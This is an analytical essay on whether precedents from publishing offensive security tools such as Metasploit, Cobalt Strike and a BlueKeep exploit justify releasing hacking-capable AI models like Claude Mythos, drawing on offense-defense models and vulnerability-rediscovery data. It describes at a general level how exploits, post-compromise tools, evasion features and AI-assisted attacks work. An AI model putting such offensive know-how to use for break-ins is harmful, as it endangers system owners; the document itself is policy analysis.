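# Where precedents from offensive security tool releases fail to transfer to AI models

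## Offensive security tools and the argument for releasing them

An offensive security tool is software built to attack computer systems. Defenders, including security companies, academics and hobbyists, write many of these tools and publish or sell them. Organizations use them to break into their own networks before attackers do. The people who do this professionally are called penetration testers, or red teams when they imitate a particular kind of adversary. Criminals and government hackers use the same tools, and security people have argued since at least the mid-1990s over whether publishing them does more good than harm. Supporters of publication have mostly prevailed. Now that AI models can hack, they and others are making the same case for releasing the models.

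### One flaw, its patch and its exploit

On May 14, 2019, Microsoft released a fix for a vulnerability, or security flaw, in Remote Desktop Services, the part of Windows that lets someone operate a computer from a distance. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2019-0708 and nicknamed BlueKeep, let an attacker run programs on a machine without a password or any action by its user. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) warned that malware exploiting the flaw could spread by itself from computer to computer, as WannaCry had done across the world in 2017.

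A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, and it protects only the machines on which someone installs it. Microsoft issued a patch for BlueKeep even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Later that month, in *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019), it cited reports that nearly a million computers connected directly to the internet were still open to attack. BlueKeep was by then a known flaw, unlike a zero-day, or unknown flaw, which has no patch because the software's maker has not yet learned of it.

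To break into a computer, an attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, meaning code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Microsoft had seen no attacks through BlueKeep when it published the patch, but by the time of the reminder it was confident that somebody had an exploit. By the end of July, Rapid7, the security company that runs the Metasploit project with outside volunteers, knew of at least one working commercial exploit (*BlueKeep CVE-2019-0708 for Windows RDP*, 2019). On September 6 it published its own exploit for free and described it in *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019).

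The published exploit was fragile and worked only on the 64-bit versions of Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2. By default, it only checked whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable. To attack the machine, the user had to enter details of the target by hand, including how the core of Windows laid out its memory, which varies with the version and with whether the computer is physical or virtual. A wrong entry crashed the target. On the server version, the attack also required audio sharing to be enabled, which it isn't by default.

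Rapid7 also told defenders how to detect the exploit. A signature is a pattern that defensive software uses to recognize a particular tool, and this exploit had at least two. Its network traffic looked much like that of a BlueKeep scanner, a program that looks for vulnerable machines, so a system that could detect the scanner would almost certainly detect the exploit. On the victim's computer, it started a process under the Windows printing service, as some older exploits had done. Signatures are a weaker remedy than a patch, however. Rapid7 warned that because a disconnection triggers the exploit, a defensive system that recognized the attack partway through and cut the connection would probably crash an unpatched machine.

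### What the main tools do

Metasploit is a free framework with a large collection of modules. According to Rapid7's *Glossary*, an exploit module runs a sequence of commands against one specific vulnerability. It usually delivers a payload, the code that runs once the attacker is in. Rapid7's *Manual Exploitation* instructions show how a tester chooses an exploit module. If the tester knows that a machine lacks a certain 2008 Windows patch and has a certain network port open, they run the module written for that missing patch.

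A Metasploit module is one fixed technique for one flaw. The BlueKeep module does not work against a computer that has the BlueKeep patch, or against any other flaw. The Metasploit collection covers many flaws, but it grows only when someone writes another module.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product used mostly after a break-in. According to its maker, operators can use its central component, a payload named Beacon, to gather information, run commands and load other programs on a compromised machine, then move to others on the same network. Beacon can stay quiet for long periods to avoid detection, and several operators can work through it together. Cobalt Strike also includes phishing email templates for gaining initial access.

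Cobalt Strike doesn't depend on a particular flaw, so no patch can stop it. Detection signatures can help. Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* reports that Google Cloud researchers published 165 detection rules for its components, hoping to push the tool back toward legitimate testers. But Cobalt Strike has features that change the traces it leaves on a network and disguise its Beacon payload in memory, because a red team imitating a skilled intruder has to be hard to catch. Any argument that publishing a tool makes it less effective should account for Cobalt Strike as well as BlueKeep.

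A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make the program crash. Researchers have tested FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video, by feeding it millions of randomly generated video files. A crash may point to a flaw that nobody knew about, which a Metasploit module cannot do. Somebody still has to work out what went wrong and whether an attacker could use it, and writing the exploit takes further work.

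### The precedent argument

Richard Bejtlich's *Security community tools help intruders* describes the usual case for publishing such tools. According to the article, testers and researchers see themselves as recreating what the best intruders can already do. An organization sets up systems insecurely, and researchers publish tools that exploit the weaknesses. Testers then run those tools against the organization at its request, and it repairs what they found. Researchers also argue that nobody can draw a firm line between offensive and defensive tools, and that finding flaws improves security in the medium and long term. Bejtlich grants each point some validity but disputes that they settle the matter.

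People who apply this reasoning to AI argue that models that can hack should be released because releasing attack tools turned out well. This "precedent argument" has four premises.

1. Attackers already have an equivalent, so a release gives them little.
2. Defenders gain more from access than attackers do.
3. Release leads to patches and signatures that blunt the tool.
4. Restriction mainly burdens defenders, because attackers find a way around it.

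All four premises seem to hold for BlueKeep. A commercial exploit was on the market weeks before Rapid7 published its module. By then the patch was almost four months old, and the module's announcement included advice on detecting it. Rapid7 justified publishing with the second and fourth premises, saying that defenders need the capabilities attackers have, especially defenders who rely on free tools. A tester with a working exploit can show a reluctant manager that an old server is open to attack.

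Even this example is not conclusive. The sale of an exploit in July does not mean that every criminal had one in September. Rapid7 remarked that there were far fewer opportunistic attacks on remote desktop systems than it had expected by then, which is consistent with most attackers still lacking a reliable exploit. Just over a million machines were also still exposed on the day the module came out, because the available patch had not been installed on them.

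If every attacker who matters has an equivalent tool, a release adds next to no harm, and even a small benefit to defenders would justify it. If attackers lack one, the argument depends on how much more defenders gain than attackers do, and on how fast patches and signatures arrive compared with the attacks.

### The same argument for AI models

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are general-purpose AI models that can find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working exploits for them. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations for defensive use. In June it launched a stronger successor, Mythos 5, together with Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse.

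Joshua Saxe made the case for openness that same month in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, after a US order had led Anthropic to switch off both new models. Saxe, who has had a long career in the security industry, argues that defenders were already doing badly. At the companies where Saxe worked, penetration testers reached their objectives alarmingly often, and Saxe thinks real attackers can likewise get into most networks when they choose to. If so, more unknown flaws would add little to what attackers can do.

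Saxe offers a way to check this. If a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, AI tools would have removed that obstacle and a flood of breaches would have followed, but Saxe saw none. Saxe admits that many intrusions go unnoticed, but intruders who accomplish anything are sometimes caught, so a large rise should have shown up somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on evidence as of June 2026, and later attacks could overturn it.

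Saxe's claim is that attackers do not need what the model offers because their existing methods suffice. This differs slightly from the premise that attackers already have an equivalent. With BlueKeep, the claim was that some attackers already had a working exploit for the same flaw. Saxe's claim could be true or false whether or not attackers have a model nearly as good as Mythos.

Saxe hopes that each human security engineer might one day direct a hundred AI agents, models that run commands and use tools over many steps toward a goal. The agents would find bugs and misconfigured systems, help people fix them, and eventually fix them on their own. Somebody first has to build dependable products around the models, and Saxe expects this to take a wide mix of people, from engineers in corporate security departments to hobbyists and graduate students. Saxe argues that restricting the models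 shuts out the successors of the academics who did the groundwork on fuzzing.

Saxe then argues from precedent, citing the 1990s fight over government controls on encryption, followed by Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system with many attack and testing tools preinstalled. Each time, Saxe writes, people raised the same fear, and the view that such tools benefit defenders won because it was correct. Saxe gives no figures for any of these cases, and winning a policy dispute is poor evidence about how much harm the tools went on to do. But Saxe does not treat the history as settling the question for good, and promises to support locking down a frontier model if the evidence ever supports doing so.

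SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* describes an open letter with 126 signatures, organized by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and they named rivals with similar abilities. They also argued that defenders urgently need such models. Zack Korman of the security startup Embroidery objected that the letter's statements contradict each other. The two claims are certainly in tension, because if attackers can turn to an equally good model that is open to everyone, so can defenders, and losing Mythos harms them less. The tension is weaker for older tools, because attackers' equivalents were often secret or expensive, and publication gave defenders something they lacked.

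Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also cite this precedent in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, but draw a more cautious lesson from it. They write that fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but that fuzzing has since become a standard part of defense, with projects such as OSS-Fuzz using it to help secure important open-source software. They expect language models to eventually favor defenders too, but think attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. They give this as a reason for letting a limited group of defenders start first. Saxe agrees with them that fuzzing became a useful defensive tool, but disagrees about how to release a model.

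### Two forms of release, and four claimed differences

A developer can release a model as a hosted service or with open weights. A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the provider can log them, refuse some, and cut off one account or all of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company kept Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to look for attempts to get around the safeguards. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, alter them and run the model in private. The Stamos letter mentions one such model, Kimi 2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

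Metasploit resembles an open-weight model in that nobody can recall the copies once people have them. A hosted model has no close counterpart among freely published tools. *Before Mythos There Was SATAN* (Andreas Maier, 2026), a comparison with a network scanner from 1995, describes hosted access as a third arrangement, neither central control nor openness, in which a private company decides who gets access. Anyone who uses Metasploit to argue for "releasing" a model therefore needs to specify which form of release they mean.

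Maier also thinks the tools themselves are different in kind, since the old scanner worked through a list of known weaknesses while Mythos can find new ones in unfamiliar code. Taken together, the objections to the precedent come to four claimed differences between models and published tools:

- A published exploit contains one fixed technique, while a model supplies the labor of an expert who can devise and adapt techniques.
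- A published exploit works on a flaw that somebody has already found, while a model can find flaws that nobody knew of.
- A published tool needs a skilled person to run each operation, while a model can run operations at scale, many at a time and with little supervision.
- A patch neutralizes a published exploit on every machine that receives it, while no patch can neutralize a model, because the model can move on to another flaw.

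## When publication helps defenders more than attackers: the theory

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security profession's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of two students who rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy objected that security researchers often wait only a month or so before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers were applying conclusions about software flaws to AI, where they might not hold.

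The framework compares how much a publication adds to attackers' ability to do harm with how much it adds to defenders' ability to prevent it. It leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a publication could fail this test and still be worthwhile.

### What a publication adds

The premise that attackers already have an equivalent corresponds to what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, which is whether a would-be attacker would have acquired the knowledge without the publication. An attacker might discover it independently or get it from another attacker who did. The commercial BlueKeep exploit is evidence of independent discovery, but not of attackers getting the knowledge from one another.

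Attackers must also notice a publication and understand it before they can use it, and they may need money, equipment or know-how that it doesn't supply. Some can exploit defensive knowledge, for instance by studying a detection system to learn how to evade it.

Together, these two factors imply that publication helps moderately capable attackers most, because the weakest can't use the knowledge and the strongest would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Its width depends on what is published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone extends upward to include nearly everyone able to apply it. Ready-made exploit code extends the zone downward, to people with very little skill. A model that can hack on plain instructions plausibly extends it in both directions, since few attackers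 could train such a model and using one takes less expertise than hacking by hand.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models counterfactual possession as the rate at which each group would acquire a substitute without the release. What a release adds to a group by a given date is the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After one year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one, so a release that is equally useful to both adds more to the defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other route to a substitute, so they gain nearly the full benefit. A release can also add more to attackers than to defenders if the model is much more useful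 for attack. In one example, attackers acquire substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release adds more to the attackers because the model is five times as useful to each of them.

Defenders gain only if the publication tells them something new and they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people will look for a solution, and whether a good one exists. A weakness may lie in a superficial detail or in the fundamentals of a system, and some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defense. Somebody also has to spread the solution. A website's owner can fix the site for every visitor, whereas a flaw in a physical lock may require millions of people to replace their locks.

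### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude both arguments and want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should adopt. Otherwise, every group can excuse its release by pointing at the others, and all of them publish something that none would have endorsed as a general policy.

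People still make this argument. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can restrict powerful hacking models to benign users anymore.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that counts much of what Shevlane and Dafoe exclude. It defines marginal risk as the risk that an open-weight model adds beyond closed models or existing technologies. An analyst first identifies the threat and the attackers, then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst next presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defenses could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

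When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, and the team knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated such a search with an open model. Defenders could also use language models, for example to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz. But the judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance would not change dramatically as models improved. It also dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The method is less dated, though according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with baselines such as these existing tools.

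The two approaches give different results for a long series of small releases. Each new model may add little to the one before and so pass a marginal-risk test, even though attackers end up with far more capability than they had at the start. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an assessment of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, judged their marginal risk small but warned about this pattern and recommended considering absolute risk as well.

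Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is better suited to setting a norm, while marginal risk is better suited to predicting the effect of one release. Their rule is much weaker when the other publisher will ignore the norm, because a developer in one country cannot decide for a competitor in another. Even then, the competitor's model matters only if it is available and good enough, since attackers gain nothing today from the expectation that somebody will eventually release one.

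### Does their pessimism about AI apply to hacking?

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that disclosing software flaws often helps security. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it easily. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw on their own, because there is a constant supply of flaws and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery.

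Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe put much AI research closer to these cases because it often lets people exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few would want to. Software that detects fake voices might require surveillance of calls, and would sometimes flag real voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer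 security.

That reasoning transfers poorly to a model that breaks into computers. Such a model mostly targets software, which people can patch, and defenders can run the same model on their own code. In this respect it resembles a fuzzer much more than a centrifuge blueprint. The social argument still applies to some of what the model can do, such as writing a persuasive email to get an employee's password.

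However, Shevlane and Dafoe's optimism about software doesn't fully transfer to AI models either, because it concerns the publication of a single flaw, which one patch can remove. The constant supply of software flaws made them more relaxed about disclosing any one flaw, but it also keeps a model useful to an attacker after each patch. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) also points out that a patch may stop the original exploit but fail against a later attack.

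So even when software can be patched, who benefits more from a model's publication depends on how fast defenders find and fix flaws compared with how fast attackers with the same model find and exploit them.

### When both sides get better

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a game played in weekly rounds. An attacker must find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to work out the flaw and attack users who haven't installed it. A panel of simulated experts, all run on one language model, used benchmark results to estimate how likely each step was to succeed in a given week.

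The expected time for each step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. With the panel's figures for GPT-4o, an older model, the steps add up to about 39 weeks for an attacker to build an exploit and 35 for a defender to ship a patch. With the figures for Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. Installing the patch then takes another 9 weeks in the game, whichever model the two sides have. Landolt and colleagues based that figure on the average time software companies take to remedy a flaw, about 63 days.

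As both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks in the game became about a quarter more frequent, and defenders' overall position barely changed. Giving defenders the new model first, while attackers kept the previous one, reduced attacks to slightly below the original level. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks. These numbers depend heavily on the simulated panel, and the game covers at most three flaws at a time. The explanation for the result is more robust than the numbers. A better model helps people write both patches and exploits faster, but it does little to make customers install updates.

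A game with three flaws can't show what happens if defenders find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied that possibility. Suppose that a system contains N flaws, that attackers find A of them and defenders find D, and that the two sides search independently. The expected number of flaws known to attackers but not to defenders is

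A × (N − D) / N.

If attackers and defenders search equally hard for flaws in a system that has 100, and each side finds 10, attackers hold an average of 9 that defenders have missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, and help defenders later, because defenders miss few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can cover the whole line.

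They applied the model to automated searches for flaws and thought the short-term effect was ambiguous. Attackers and defenders with similar tools may find many of the same flaws, which favors defenders, so the result depends partly on how much their finds overlap. In the long run, they expected defenders to win if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. This is probably the best theoretical argument for releasing a strong AI model, but it applies only once tools reach that level, and it gives no assurance that a particular release will get defenders there.

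Their formula also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, which leaves out the patching and waiting that dominate Landolt and colleagues' game. When attacks cost little, fixing flaws faster may matter more than finding more of them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares defenders who can invest only in finding flaws with defenders who can also invest in responding faster. At the lowest attack cost in the paper, defenders do best by putting all the additional money into response, and their total cost falls from 6.57 to 4.10 units.

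### An invented example of added harm

All of these models focus on who has a capability and when, and less on how much an attacker can do with it. Added harm, meaning the harm with a release minus the harm without it, can be large even among attackers who already know the technique. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

In a hypothetical case with 100 expert crews and 10,000 novices, a release leaves the experts' success rate unchanged but lets them attack five times as often. Novices attack as often as before but succeed more often.

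| | Attempts per attacker per month | Success rate | Break-ins per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, before | 2 | 50% | 100 |
| Novices, before | 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Experts, with AI | 10 | 50% | 500 |
| Novices, with AI | 1 | 2% | 200 |

The release raises break-ins from 110 a month to 700, an increase of 590. The experts account for 400 of those additional break-ins because they already had the technique but lacked the labor to use it on more targets. Someone who asked only whether attackers had an equivalent would have put the experts' contribution at zero. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" to describe how skilled people's limited time has restricted the number of targets they can attack. Saxe's observation that attackers can get into most networks they choose is compatible with the example, since the experts' success rate was already high and the release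 lets them choose more networks.

The example assumes that extra labor finds extra victims. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives some support for that, arguing that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit. The fivefold increase in attempts is more doubtful. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine attack scenarios using the same factors, multiplying the number of attackers by attempts, success rate and damage per attack. Attempts per attacker were not the largest source of change in any scenario, either with the AI of late 2025 or with a hypothetical system able to solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. The reasons given included the risk of attracting the police and a shortage of attack infrastructure. However, most of the estimates came from simulated experts, and Murray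 and colleagues call the results illustrative. If the expert attackers in the invented example still made only two attempts a month, the release would add 190 break-ins, all by novices, instead of 590.

Defenders would respond, but to get back to 110 break-ins they would have to cut every success rate by about 84%. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) gives a reason to think this is easier than it sounds. If an attack must get past several independent layers of defense, its chance of success is the product of its chances of getting past each one. Three more layers that each stop half of the attacks reaching them would reduce success by 87.5%. This works only if the layers fail independently and every potential victim installs them. The effect is also weaker against attackers who learn from failure. In Lohn's extreme case, each layer stops an attacker once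 and never again, so another layer adds only two attempts to the attacker's work. Defenders then have to detect the attacker before they have made enough attempts to get through.

A published exploit for one flaw might raise novices to the same 2% but not help the experts, who have their own. In that case, it would add 190 break-ins in total if a patch made it useless after a month, or about 400 if victims took an average of 63 days to install the patch. The model would keep adding 590 a month, because its users can move on to another flaw. That comes to 7,080 in a year if defenders make no progress, or about 3,540 if they achieve the 84% cut after six months.

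## What records of past tool releases show

Researchers can't measure how much harm the release of a tool such as Metasploit added, because they can't count the break-ins that would have happened if its developers had kept it private. They have instead studied who uses published tools, how often separate groups find the same flaw, and how soon attacks follow published exploit code.

### Who uses published tools

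Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, set out to map which hacking groups used which free attack tools. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, wrote that people had argued for years, with very little evidence on either side, about publishing such tools.

Many attackers copy parts of a public tool into their own malware. The copied code is hard to recognize because the same source code produces different machine code under different compiler settings. Virus Bulletin's *The OST map* describes how Litvak compiled each tool in many configurations to generate as many of the possible machine-code patterns as he could, then searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. If researchers had already attributed a matching sample to a group, the match linked that group to the tool, even if nobody had reported the connection.

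Information Security Buzz's *Expert On Malware Gangs Love Open Source Offensive Hacking Tools* (2020) reports a total of 129 tools. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports a smaller count. Intezer checked 80 projects for code reuse and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports.

Attackers most often adopted memory injection libraries and remote access trojans. A memory injection library loads code directly into a running program's memory, so there may be no file on the disk for antivirus software to scan. A remote access trojan lets an intruder control an infected computer from a distance. The leading remote access trojan projects were Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar.

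The users ranged from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave away its origin. A middle group, mostly criminals, could customize the tools, and the most skilled built them into their own toolsets. Litvak thought criminals had a particular reason to use free tools, because they have less money than government hackers to build their own.

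Even well-resourced attackers benefited from public tools. For two years, the hacking group Turla used Metasploit for the first step of its infections. If an infection failed, Turla withdrew and left behind only the traces of a tool that anyone could have used. Turla could presumably have written its own code for this step, but it would not have hidden who was behind the attack. People who assume that attackers already have an equivalent tool overlook this benefit, which exists only because the tool is public.

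Defenders can also benefit from the copying. Litvak used the compiled code to write signatures. These are harder to evade than signatures based on a program's text, which attackers can easily change. By searching for one of the memory injection libraries, Intezer found many samples of tools belonging to the hacking group Lazarus that security products had almost entirely missed. This only partly supports the premise that release leads to signatures, because the Lazarus tools went mostly unnoticed until someone searched for the library, even though it was public.

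Litvak's map shows that many attackers adopted published tools, but not how many more victims they reached as a result or what defenders did with the same tools. Litvak told the Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was missing. He doubted that remote access trojans and similar frameworks were very beneficial, since they give an intruder everything needed for the next break-in.

### What attackers save and what defenders gain

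Bejtlich argues against publication on economic grounds. Defenders had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive. Intruders used to bear the cost of developing their own tools, but penetration testers and researchers now develop tools for them. Publication also spreads techniques. A few top groups might use a private tool against a small number of targets, but once a researcher publishes an equivalent, any criminal can use it against anyone.

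Bejtlich also questions the usual evidence that attackers already had an equivalent tool. Investigators often find top groups using public tools, but they can't tell whether a group set aside its own tool or never had one. He thinks public researchers are now at least as capable as many top groups, in which case some publications give even those groups something new. He cites cases collected by Andrew Thompson of the security company Mandiant, but gives no figures for how much money attackers save or how many more attacks they carry out.

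Thompson wrote that there was "no viable justification" for releasing attack tools to everyone. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply from someone who works with red teams, argues that free tools let organizations with little money test their own systems. Security companies also study popular tools, so attackers who use one without modifying it are more likely to be caught. And restriction often fails. Many pirated copies of Cobalt Strike exist, and the Shadow Brokers stole attack tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published them.

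The reply's best example is Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers. By this account, its author published it after someone stole it from him at a conference in Russia, so at least one attacker had it before defenders knew about it. Many security products can now counter it well. Attackers also kept using it, and Litvak searched malware for code from Mimikatz and other tools.

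The Shadow Brokers leak is a weaker example. According to the reply, the leak got flaws fixed, but Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue, the most damaging of the leaked exploits, a month earlier. The theft does show that even the NSA could not keep its tools secret. But publication gave a powerful exploit to people who had not been using it while many computers still lacked the patch, and the people behind WannaCry used it within about a month.

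Empire, an attack framework built on the Windows scripting language PowerShell, caused a similar argument. Its developers had written that they expected both malware authors and red teams to keep using it, and Bejtlich asked why, in that case, they were still improving it. Miessler answered in *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control* that red teams need such tools to convince defenders to take a threat seriously. The history of PowerShell gives this some support, since its security did improve. SpecterOps' *A Push Toward Transparency* (2018) credits the improvement to researchers sharing what they knew, though SpecterOps publishes attack tools itself and has an interest in that explanation.

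Both sides could be right about Empire, since a tool can save attackers money and also push Microsoft to make Windows safer. But attackers save money as soon as they download the tool, while defenders benefit only after someone builds a countermeasure and others install it. Bejtlich thinks it is hopeless to ask researchers to stop publishing, so he asks them to include advice on detection and mitigation with each tool, as Rapid7 did for BlueKeep.

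### How often two groups find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured how often a second party independently finds a flaw that someone else has already found. This rediscovery rate is a partial measure of what attackers would have had anyway.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, studied more than 200 exploits for unknown flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group of vulnerability researchers given the pseudonym BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the flaws outsiders had since found and made public.

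Over the whole 14 years, outsiders exposed about 40% of the exploits. But a group that stockpiles exploits would regularly discard the ones that had become public, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of the remaining stock that outsiders exposed in each period. The median was 5.76% for a year and 0.87% for 90 days. They estimated that an exploit lasted an average of 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

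*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software developers' records of reported flaws. It covered only serious flaws and counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same one.

| Software | Serious flaws | Flaws reported by more than one party | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
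| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures correct the first version of the study, which counted some repeat reports by the same person or by Google's automated fuzzing system as Chrome duplicates. Removing such errors lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

The true rediscovery rates are probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Less serious flaws may be rediscovered more often. At Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs paying people to report flaws, the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most serious category and 28.1% for the next.

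The two studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws they could turn into working exploits, mostly in closed-source products such as Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open-source software and included flaws that might be hard to exploit. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws than public researchers do and use different techniques, since manual analysis often finds flaws that a fuzzer doesn't.

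The method of counting also explains part of the disagreement. RAND's 5.76% is a share of the entire stock, including exploits that had already survived for years. Counting from the day of discovery gives a higher figure. Ablon and Bogart's survival analysis of 127 of the exploits found that a quarter of the flaws were public within 1.51 years. At a steady rate, that would be about 17% in the first year, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, Firefox and Android. However, the survival analysis left out flaws in abandoned software, which nobody will patch.

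The 6.9-year average may not apply to other sellers either. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of the exploit seller Exodus put the average closer to one year. The exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average.

None of these figures measure how often criminals or spies find a flaw and keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this criticism of the RAND study, which measured only how often flaws became public. It also applies to Herr and colleagues' figures, because criminals who keep a flaw secret don't report it to Google. Still, even for Android, almost four out of five flaws were reported by only one finder, so a researcher who publishes an unknown flaw can't assume that attackers already have it.

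Low overlap also reduces the benefit of disclosure. Ablon and Bogart point out that flaws may be so plentiful that an attacker who loses one can usually find another. If so, patching a single flaw protects people only modestly.

Most published exploits, however, are for known flaws, and it is more plausible that attackers have their own equivalents of these. Once BUSBY's developers had found an exploitable flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to write a fully working exploit, and they finished 71% within a month. Other skilled attackers could probably work at a similar pace after a patch or public report showed them where to look. They had enough time to write their own BlueKeep exploit in the months between the patch and Rapid7's module, but less skilled attackers might never have managed it.

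### What happens after exploit code comes out

Publishing an exploit does not usually lead to observed attacks. *Prioritization to Prediction*, by Kenna Security, a company that helps organizations decide which flaws to fix first, found exploit code for 23% of published flaws but attacks on only 2%. Even if every attacked flaw had published code, more than 90% of the flaws with code had no observed attacks.

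The hosts of Kenna Security's podcast *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?* said that a flaw with published exploit code is seven times as likely to be exploited as one without. That figure cannot show that publication caused the attacks, because researchers and attackers are both drawn to flaws that are easy to exploit or present in popular software.

*Responsible Exposure?*, by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, reported that attackers gained an average of 47 days when exploit code came out before the patch. It also said that earlier detection may explain part of this gain, because published code helps antivirus companies write signatures and they may have noticed attacks sooner that would have happened anyway.

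A follow-up, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, used data from nearly 500 organizations with 13 million machines and covered flaws published from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. The study also tested two benefits that supporters claim for early release, faster patching and earlier detection, and found evidence for neither. Organizations took about 10 days longer to fix flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch.

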